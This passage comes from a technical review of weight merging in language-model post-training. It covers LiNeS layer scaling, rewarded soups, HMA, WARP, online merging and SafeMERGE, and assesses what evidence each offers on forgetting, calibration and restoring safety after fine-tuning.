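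Two details make these gains harder to interpret. The researchers decided to scale only the decoder after seeing results on the eight question-answering tasks, which are also part of the merging tests. They don't report the factor they applied to the encoder's updates. If it differed from the decoder's average factor, some of the gain could come from a better balance between encoder and decoder rather than from scaling by depth.

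### Rewarded soups and the Llama-2 test

The Llama-2 experiment is closer to alignment tuning. It builds on rewarded soups, a method that Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023 for users with different priorities. Training a new model for every mix of priorities would be expensive, so the developer trains one model per reward and blends their weights. As Wang and colleagues describe it, both models start from the same SFT checkpoint, and the blend is

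θ = θ_SFT + λτ₁ + (1 − λ)τ₂

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the task vectors of the models trained on the first and second reward. A user who cares only about the first reward gets λ = 1, and one who cares equally about both gets λ = 0.5. Moving between them requires no further training.

The researchers trained two versions of Llama-2 7B to summarise Reddit posts, using PPO and LoRA with a rank of 64. One version was rewarded for summaries people would like, and the other for summaries faithful to the post, with a separate reward model scoring each quality. They then blended the two versions in different proportions, set by λ, generated summaries for 1,000 test posts and averaged each reward. Blends with LiNeS had a better Pareto front than rewarded soups, the same blends without LiNeS, over the whole range of λ.

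However, the researchers set α = β = 1, "for computational reasons". Llama-2 7B has 32 layers, so the factor for layer ℓ was 1 + (ℓ − 1)/31:

| Layer | 1 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor in the Llama-2 test | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.48 | 1.74 | 2.00 |
| Factor against forgetting, with γ = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

This test left the shallowest layer's update unchanged and scaled up the update to every deeper layer, up to double in the last one. When LiNeS reduces forgetting, it does so by moving shallow layers back towards the starting checkpoint. No layer moved back in this test, so its result provides little evidence about forgetting.

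The improvement might not depend on depth. The scaling factors averaged 1.5, and if training stopped before the rewards peaked, moving further in the same direction could raise them regardless of which layers changed most. Blending also tends to shrink the update. If two task vectors have the same length and lie at right angles, averaging them gives a vector 71% as long as either one. If every layer changed equally, the LiNeS factors would lengthen this blend to about 108% of the length of either original vector. A uniform factor of 1.5 would have nearly the same effect on length, but the experiment did not include one.

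When Wang and colleagues averaged the ImageNet models, they included a baseline that scaled every layer's update by the same factor. The best such factor added 0.18 points, compared with 0.48 for LiNeS, so more than a third of the gain didn't require scaling by depth. That share could differ for Llama-2.

Amplifying PPO's updates might also raise the rewards without improving the summaries, because reward models can overrate text and PPO tends to exploit such errors. The study reports no human ratings of the summaries and no scores on earlier tasks, though a larger update could well have increased forgetting.

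### Where fine-tuning changes a language model

Using LiNeS against forgetting makes sense if the changes to shallow layers contribute little to the new behaviour but cause much of the damage to old abilities. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on both points in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which compares the pre-trained and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

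The largest changes were in the deepest layers. In OLMo2-32B, the similarity between the two versions' internal representations stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94 by the last layer. A similarity of 1 would mean that the representations had the same structure. The researchers also fine-tuned models themselves and measured how much the attention weights changed. In OLMo2-13B, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers and rose after the midpoint to more than 0.10 in the last layer.

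These results fit the idea that the new behaviour depends mostly on deep layers, and they suggest that LiNeS would discard less of the update than its average scaling factor implies. For example, if the size of the change were 0.05 in every layer of the first half and then rose steadily to 0.10, LiNeS with γ = 0.2 would have an average scaling factor of 0.6 but keep about 75% of the task vector's length.

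However, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of a change poorly predicts the damage it does. A small change in the first layer can also affect every layer after it.

Zhao and colleagues argue that forgetting happens mainly in the last layers, where new information overwrites old features, while the middle layers can absorb new information without much loss. If they are right, LiNeS would preserve the most harmful changes in full.

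To test this, they replaced blocks of layers in the pre-trained models with the same blocks from the SFT versions, and vice versa. In one example with OLMo2-13B, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.2, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. These differences are too small to support either view. Even on the full test of roughly 14,000 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Using the same questions for every version reduces the noise, but an effect this small would matter little in practice.

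They found larger differences when they trained the models. They divided each model into five segments and trained LoRA adapters in only some of them. OLMo2-7B solved 37.5% of the GSM8K maths problems when they trained one of the three inner segments, and 28% when they trained every layer. Training only the first segment (nearest the input) or only the last (nearest the output) generally worked poorly. When they divided OLMo2-13B into ten segments and tested how well it recognised toxic text, its accuracy was 45.0% after training the first segment, 47.7% after the fifth and 38.2% after the last.

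This suggests that the middle layers are a good place to learn a new task, but not necessarily that they hold most of what ordinary fine-tuning teaches, because when training can change only one part of a network, all the learning has to happen there, even if ordinary fine-tuning would spread it across more layers.

The paper is also inconsistent about which segment worked best in OLMo2-7B. It describes the segment as "upper-middle", but its code for the segment places it second from the input. This matters for anyone using the result to choose scaling factors, because with γ = 0.2, LiNeS would keep about 44% of the update in the second fifth of the network and 76% in the fourth.

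To measure forgetting, Zhao and colleagues compared perplexity on the text of two benchmarks after training different parts of OLMo2-13B:

| Layers trained | IFEval text | MT-Bench text |
|---|---|---|
| Middle segments | 14.54 | 13.60 |
| Segment nearest the output | 14.65 | 13.72 |
| All layers | 14.70 | 13.76 |

Training the middle segments kept perplexity closest to that of the untuned model. But the differences are only about 1%, and perplexity on instructions and chat questions doesn't show whether a model can still translate or do arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence that changes to deep layers cause more forgetting. The analysis also excludes models trained with RLHF or DPO, which may change different layers.

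### Does the best factor rise steadily with depth?

Even if deep layers should keep more of their updates than shallow ones, the best scaling factors may not increase linearly with depth. In CLIP, the factors that other methods learned from data increased with depth on average, much as LiNeS assumes. Xu, Chen and Yin (2026), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, found no such pattern when they learned step sizes for the layers of language models.

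Their method adapts a model to each prompt separately. The model takes up to five training steps on the text of the prompt, writes its answer and then returns to its original weights. A small second network sets the size of each step for every layer, with separate values for two of the attention matrices. The researchers trained this network on about 30,000 examples to choose step sizes that made the correct answer more probable.

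Learning a separate step size for each layer sometimes worked much better than learning one for all layers. For Llama 3.3 70B on a mixed set of tasks, one training step with separate step sizes reduced the average loss per answer token from 2.21 to 1.66, compared with 2.17 for a single step size. But the learned step sizes did not consistently rise or fall with depth, and those of neighbouring layers could differ by a factor of ten or more.

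This is only indirect evidence about LiNeS, because Xu and colleagues' method sets the step size before an update to help the model learn more from one prompt, while LiNeS scales an update after training to protect other abilities. They also found that using the average step sizes for all prompts reduced the benefit, so some of the irregularity comes from adapting to individual prompts. Still, the results suggest that LiNeS's linear scaling could miss large differences between layers in a language model.

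### How HMA's ratios compare with LiNeS

The best support for LiNeS in preference-tuned language models comes from the experiments that led to HMA. Lin and colleagues partly restored only the shallow layers, which improved both reward and reading comprehension.

Their hand-set ratios point in the same direction if α is the share of the old model, as their plots suggest, but in the opposite direction if their formula is taken literally. Under the first interpretation, one pattern they tried keeps 70% of the update in the first part of the network and 80% in the other two parts. The table compares this pattern with a LiNeS schedule that keeps the same average share (γ ≈ 0.53).

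| Layers | Hand-set pattern | LiNeS |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 9–17 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 18–26 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Even on this more favourable reading, LiNeS is steeper, because it always keeps the entire update in the last layer, while the hand-set pattern restores a fifth of the old weights there. HMA also has a setting that limits how much its fitted ratios can differ. At the highest value Lin and colleagues tried, no block's ratio could be more than about 2.1 times another's. The experiments therefore support restoring more of the old weights in the shallow layers, but they do not show that the deepest layers should keep their entire update.

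HMA could also help test the assumption behind LiNeS that changes to shallow layers contribute little to the tuned model's answers. HMA sets each block's ratio by how much that block contributes to those answers, so if the assumption holds, the fitted ratios should rise with depth even without a constraint that forces them to.

### A proposed test on a 32-layer DPO model

Zephyr-7B-β would suit a direct test. It has 32 layers, and both the DPO model and the SFT checkpoint it started from, Mistral-7B-SFT-β, are public. It also seems to have lost some ability that editing can recover, since Lin and colleagues' blends scored higher on reading when they contained more of the SFT model.

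The task vector should be the DPO weights minus the SFT weights. Subtracting the pre-trained Mistral-7B weights instead would leave the SFT changes in the task vector, and LiNeS would then also undo much of the instruction-following training in the shallow layers.

The embeddings turn tokens into numbers before the first layer, so they should get the smallest factor, γ. The output head turns the last layer's result into token probabilities. The published LiNeS code would give it γ as well, and HMA gives it the average ratio, but a factor of 1 would fit the reasoning behind LiNeS. The test should include both γ and 1 for the head and for the normalisation step before it. Some other models use one matrix for both embeddings and output, which would need a single factor. If DPO barely changed these weights, the choice won't matter.

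Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format that can represent only certain values, so scaled weights are rounded. If DPO moved a weight to the next available value, keeping 20% of the change rounds it back to the old value, while keeping 60% rounds it to the new one. With γ = 0.2, LiNeS would return such weights to their pre-DPO values in layers 1–12 and leave them at their DPO values in layers 13–32. A uniform factor of 0.6 would leave them all at their DPO values. Calculating and running the edited models with 32-bit weights avoids this problem.

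**Choosing γ.** The test should try values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The rule that Wang and colleagues used for image models divides the edited model's target accuracy by the tuned model's. This does not work for rewards, which have no natural zero. A better measure is the share of the gain that remains:

(R_edited − R_start) / (R_tuned − R_start)

If tuning raises the reward from 5.0 to 6.8 and the edited model scores 6.6, it has kept 89% of the gain. One could choose the smallest γ that keeps, say, 95% of the gain on a separate set of prompts, which requires no data from old tasks. A second version could choose γ using a few old tasks and report results only on the others.

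**Baselines.** The most important comparison is with ordinary model averaging at every ratio, because a single uniform factor might happen to be a poor choice. Other schedules with the same average factor can show which part of the LiNeS rule matters:

| Schedule | Layer 1 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiNeS | 0.20 | 0.59 | 1.00 | |
| Uniform | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Whether depth matters |
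| Reversed | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.20 | Whether deep layers should keep more |
| Two halves | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Whether a gradual rise is better than a sudden one |
| Highest in the middle | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Whether the deepest layers also need restoring |

HMA with three blocks and a DPO run at a lower learning rate should also be baselines. If the lower learning rate gives the same trade-off between reward and forgetting, a developer who can repeat the training may not need to edit the weights afterward.

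A test of LiNeS on language models could use reading and common-sense questions to choose settings, and hold out translation, maths, programming and refusal of harmful requests for the final results. It should count newly wrong and newly right answers separately, and check long answers for repetition or incoherence. The judge of answer quality should not be the reward model used to choose γ.

Comparing all the schedules on the same tuned model removes much of the noise between training runs. But the public Zephyr model comes from a single run, so the experimenters should also train several DPO models from the same SFT checkpoint with different random seeds. Repeating the test with a LoRA model tuned to one user's choices would show whether the results extend to personalisation. The target measure there should be how often the edited model still favours that user's preferred answers.

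## Model merging in current post-training pipelines

Lin and colleagues averaged models from before and after one stage of RLHF. Finished models often go through several stages with much more data, so their weights may have moved further. Two studies tested averaging on such models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* concludes that merging does not yet reliably reduce forgetting, but Hu and colleagues found merged models that were better calibrated than the aligned model and, on some tests, more accurate than both models they came from.

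### Three merges with mixed results

Harmon and colleagues merged three tuned 7-billion-parameter models with their starting checkpoints. One was a coding model, and the other two, OpenThinker and OpenThinker3, were trained from Qwen 2.5 Instruct on written-out reasoning. For the coding model, the researchers also report results for spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

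The table shows the percentage of questions each model could answer without guessing, after the correction for lucky guesses. The OpenThinker rows cover only MMLU. Some figures are ranges because the paper's comparisons differ slightly.

| Merge | Starting model | Tuned model | Blend with 20% starting model | Blend with 80% starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker, averaging | 66 | 60 | 63 | 67 |
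| OpenThinker3, averaging | 64–68 | 64–67 | 25 | 32 |
| Coding model, averaging | 58 | 54 | 55–56 | 53–54 |
| Coding model, SLERP | 58–59 | 54 | 49–50 | 44–46 |

When OpenThinker3 was merged with another model, the merged models often repeated words or phrases, typically without giving a final answer, although both original models worked well. The cliffs French described suggest that this kind of failure is possible.

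Blending worked much better with OpenThinker. The blend with 80% of the starting model forgot only 3.6% of the questions, out of a possible 66.1%. It also kept most of the gain in maths, scoring 70.1%, compared with 65.3% for the starting model and 72.1% for OpenThinker. The researchers call the overall improvement marginal, which is fair relative to the starting model. But the blend's average score was seven points higher than OpenThinker's, which made up for the whole average loss from tuning. MMLU's multiple-choice maths is easier than the long problems that reasoning models are trained to solve, so the blend may have lost more skill at those problems than these scores indicate.

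The coding result is harder to interpret because the paper may have mislabelled the models. It describes merging the Qwen 2.5 base model with Qwen 2.5 Coder, but in almost every subject the figures for the unmerged models match those given elsewhere in the paper for Qwen 2.5 Coder and its instruction-tuned version. If those were the models merged, the experiment tested undoing instruction tuning, which is closer to the alignment tax.

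The poor SLERP scores are also surprising. When two sets of weights point in nearly the same direction, the arc that SLERP follows almost coincides with the straight line of linear interpolation. At an angle of 10 degrees, the midpoint of the line is only 0.4% closer to the origin than the midpoint of the arc. Hu and colleagues got nearly identical multiple-choice scores with the two methods, so a problem with the settings could explain part of the difference here.

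Harmon and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. One is that they merged only two checkpoints at a time, while earlier work often merged eight or more. Lin and colleagues also merged two, so this is unlikely to be the main reason. The other is that the weights had drifted further apart than is usual in merging studies. The OpenThinker models fit this explanation, because the first was trained on about 114,000 examples and OpenThinker3 on about 1.2 million. But the two models also differ in their data and training settings, and Harmon and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved.

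### Better calibration, at a cost

Hu and colleagues blended pre-trained Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with their released instruction-tuned versions, so the task vector covered all of the post-training. They measured calibration with expected calibration error, which groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, with zero meaning perfect calibration.

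The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B. λ is the share of the post-training update that the blend keeps. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and a higher ToxiGen score means safer behaviour around toxic text.

| λ | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Hard maths problems | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pre-trained) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
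| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 38.8% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 48.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

Post-training had made the model far too confident. A calibration error of 0.53 at 40% accuracy means that it gave its answers an average probability of about 93%. The blend with λ = 0.4 removed more than half of this error and was more accurate than both original models. Its 4.4-point lead over the tuned model is well beyond sampling error, since MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions.

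Larger models also gained. Gemma 3 27B reached 51.9% at its best blending ratio, compared with 49.4% before post-training and 47.8% after it. On MMLU-Pro, blending cut Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error from 0.19 to 0.06 but did not raise its accuracy above the tuned model's 37.7%.

The improvement did not extend to instruction following. At λ = 0.4, Gemma 3 12B lost almost half of its IFEval score. Llama's score fell from 73.0% to 39.2% even though the blend kept 90% of the update. Developers would be unlikely to accept that loss in an assistant, even for better calibration.

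Safety scores could fall just as abruptly. Moving Gemma a tenth of the way back toward the pre-trained model lowered its ToxiGen score by 28 points. The score then stayed at about 43 for every λ up to 0.5. This could happen if the model gave the same answer to every item, so ToxiGen may partly measure whether the model does the task at all. The researchers argue that a blend is at least as safe as the pre-trained model, which is already public. Their results for Qwen 2.5 7B don't quite support this, since the pre-trained model scored 60.3 on ToxiGen and the blends scored between 57.8 and 59.3.

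Developers who need only better calibration can use temperature scaling, a simpler option that makes a model's probabilities less extreme without changing its weights or which answer it ranks first. Hu and colleagues point out that it needs labelled examples for each task and cannot raise accuracy.

The experiments also included values of λ above 1. At λ = 1.5, Gemma 3 12B scored 29.5% on MMLU-Pro and 33.9% on the maths problems. These results are a reason for caution about the Llama-2 test of LiNeS, which also enlarged updates by a factor of 1.5 on average. However, that test used much smaller updates from a single stage of training, so the enlargement may have done less damage.

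### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies tested the models. On MMLU-Pro, Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the listed options. Harmon and colleagues had the models reason in writing, for up to about 32,000 tokens, and then state an answer. A blend may rank the options well but make mistakes in a long answer. Hu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the blends beat both original models on multiple-choice questions but did worse than the tuned model on most tests that required writing.

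This cannot be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues recovered translation, which also requires writing, and OpenThinker still worked after merging in the same tests where OpenThinker3 did not. The path between the two checkpoints must matter too. Hu and colleagues attribute their gains to linear mode connectivity, which means that all models on the straight line between two checkpoints perform reasonably well. They assume that this holds for a tuned model and its starting checkpoint, but it evidently did not hold for OpenThinker3 and Qwen 2.5 Instruct.

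More training makes a merge more likely to fail, but the amount of training is only a rough guide. The Gemma and Qwen models had also been through extensive post-training, and their blends still worked on multiple-choice tests. Shenfeld and colleagues found that how far the weights move is a poor predictor of forgetting, so it may also be a poor predictor of failed merges. Testing a blend directly is safer. If an equal blend scores far below both original models on written answers, adjusting the ratio more finely is unlikely to help much.

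The studies also use different reference points. Harmon and colleagues mainly compare the blended model with the tuned model, so their "forgetting" includes new skills that the blend loses by moving back toward the starting checkpoint. In their appendix, they compare the blend with the starting checkpoint, which is the relevant comparison for the alignment tax.

### Merging during training

If a long path causes the trouble, merging at intervals during training might avoid it. Ramé and colleagues, who had introduced rewarded soups, proposed a method of this kind in 2024 called WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies). Each round has four steps:

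1. Train several copies of the model separately with reinforcement learning. The KL penalty compares each copy with a running average of its own weights instead of a fixed reference model.
2. Merge the copies' task vectors with SLERP.
3. Move the merged model part of the way back towards the weights from which the round began.
4. Start the next round from the result.

SLERP matters more here than when merging a model with its own starting checkpoint, because the copies' task vectors can be nearly orthogonal. Plain averaging would then shrink the update, as it can in rewarded soups. SLERP preserves the update's length, and step 3 then shortens it by a chosen amount.

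WARP limits each round's change more strictly than the total change, so the model can still move far from its original weights over many rounds. For example, if training would raise a weight by 1.0 in every round and step 3 keeps 30% of each change, the weight rises by 0.3 after one round and by 1.5 after five.

In experiments with Google's Gemma models, WARP reached higher rewards at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the measure that RLHF normally controls. But a model with low divergence on the tuning prompts can still lose other abilities, as InstructGPT did.

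*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* takes the idea further and merges at every training step:

1. Calculate the change to the weights that an ordinary optimiser would make.
2. Take the SFT task vector, the difference between the SFT model and the pre-trained one.
3. Thin out both. One version drops entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Another keeps the largest entries and resolves conflicts of sign, as TIES-Merging does.
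4. Add a weighted combination of the two to the current weights, and repeat.

The alternatives tested included ordinary training, LoRA, a KL penalty and merging after training. Because online merging pulls every step in the direction that SFT took, it should be best at preserving what the model learned in SFT. There is less reason to expect it to restore abilities that SFT damaged. Harmon and colleagues list online merging among the known remedies for forgetting, but tested only merging after training.

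### SafeMERGE: choosing layers by measurement

Merging can also address the reverse of the alignment tax, in which later tuning weakens alignment. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four chat models on school maths using LoRA. This made the models answer harmful requests more often, although the maths data contained nothing harmful. SafeMERGE merges only the layers where tuning has departed from safe behaviour.

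For each layer, it first subtracts the pre-trained weights from the aligned model's weights. The result, V, represents what alignment changed. It then compares the fine-tuning update ΔW with the part of that update that lies in the directions of V:

ρ = cos(ΔW, V Vᵀ ΔW)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two, and Vᵀ is the transpose of V. If alignment had changed a layer in only one direction, ρ would be 1 for an update along that direction and 0.71 for an update at 45 degrees to it. SafeMERGE marks a layer as unsafe if ρ is below a threshold, which worked best at about 0.65 to 0.75.

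The method blends the marked layers' updates with those of a second LoRA model instead of replacing the layers outright. The researchers trained this second model on up to 2,500 examples of safe answers to harmful prompts. The table shows accuracy on the maths problems and the percentage of answers to harmful requests that an automatic judge rated unsafe.

| Model | Maths: original, tuned, merged | Unsafe answers: original, tuned, merged |
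|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.7, 27.4, 27.0 | 5.0, 27.8, 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8, 78.2, 78.5 | 11.3, 28.3, 8.8 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 58.4, 70.1, 72.9 | 18.2, 25.3, 8.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.6, 77.0, 78.4 | 14.2, 22.1, 10.1 |

Three of the merged models gave fewer unsafe answers than the original chat models. Restoring layers to their old values could hardly have caused this reduction, so some of the benefit must come from the additional safety training.

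The method of choosing layers made a large difference. When Djuhera and colleagues chose them by a distance measure instead of cosine similarity, Llama 3.1's maths accuracy fell to 42.1%, and 17.4% of its answers were still unsafe. The size of a change therefore doesn't reliably predict how much harm it does, which is also true of forgetting.

The cosine test can detect that fine-tuning has moved a layer's weights in directions unrelated to safety, but it does not distinguish helpful from harmful changes along the safety directions. Reversing the sign of ΔW reverses both quantities in the formula, so ρ stays the same. An update that strengthens what alignment did to a layer therefore gets the same score as one that undoes it.

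LiNeS sets each layer's scaling factor by depth alone and needs only the weights from before and after tuning. SafeMERGE adapts to each tuning run, but it also needs the pre-trained weights and a safety-tuned model. None of the four other defences in its main comparison scales layers by depth, so it is unclear how much SafeMERGE's layer measurements improve on that simpler rule.

The same test would also be difficult to use against the alignment tax. Developers release models from before and after alignment, which provide a natural reference direction for safety. Translation and reading comprehension usually have no such pair, and a developer who wanted to protect many abilities would need a direction for each.

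### What developers use merging for

In their 2025 technical reports, several developers described using merging for different purposes. Google's report on Gemma 3 lists an improved version of WARP among the methods behind its reinforcement learning. The instruction-tuned Gemma models that Hu and colleagues blended had therefore probably already been merged, which may have helped keep them connected to their pre-trained versions.

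To build Command A, Cohere trained separate expert models for areas such as code, maths and safety, merged them, and then tuned the result further on preferences. Cohere wanted to combine skills that different teams could develop in parallel. Moonshot AI used merging to save computation in Kimi k1.5, averaging a model that reasons at great length with one that gives shorter answers.

Other developers use merging to transfer skills between models. Harmon and colleagues cite a project that merged a 70-billion-parameter model tuned for a particular language with a reasoning model, to add reasoning while preserving the language skills. Hu and colleagues describe ParamΔ, which adds the task vector from instruction tuning to a newer version of the pre-trained model, so developers don't have to repeat the tuning.
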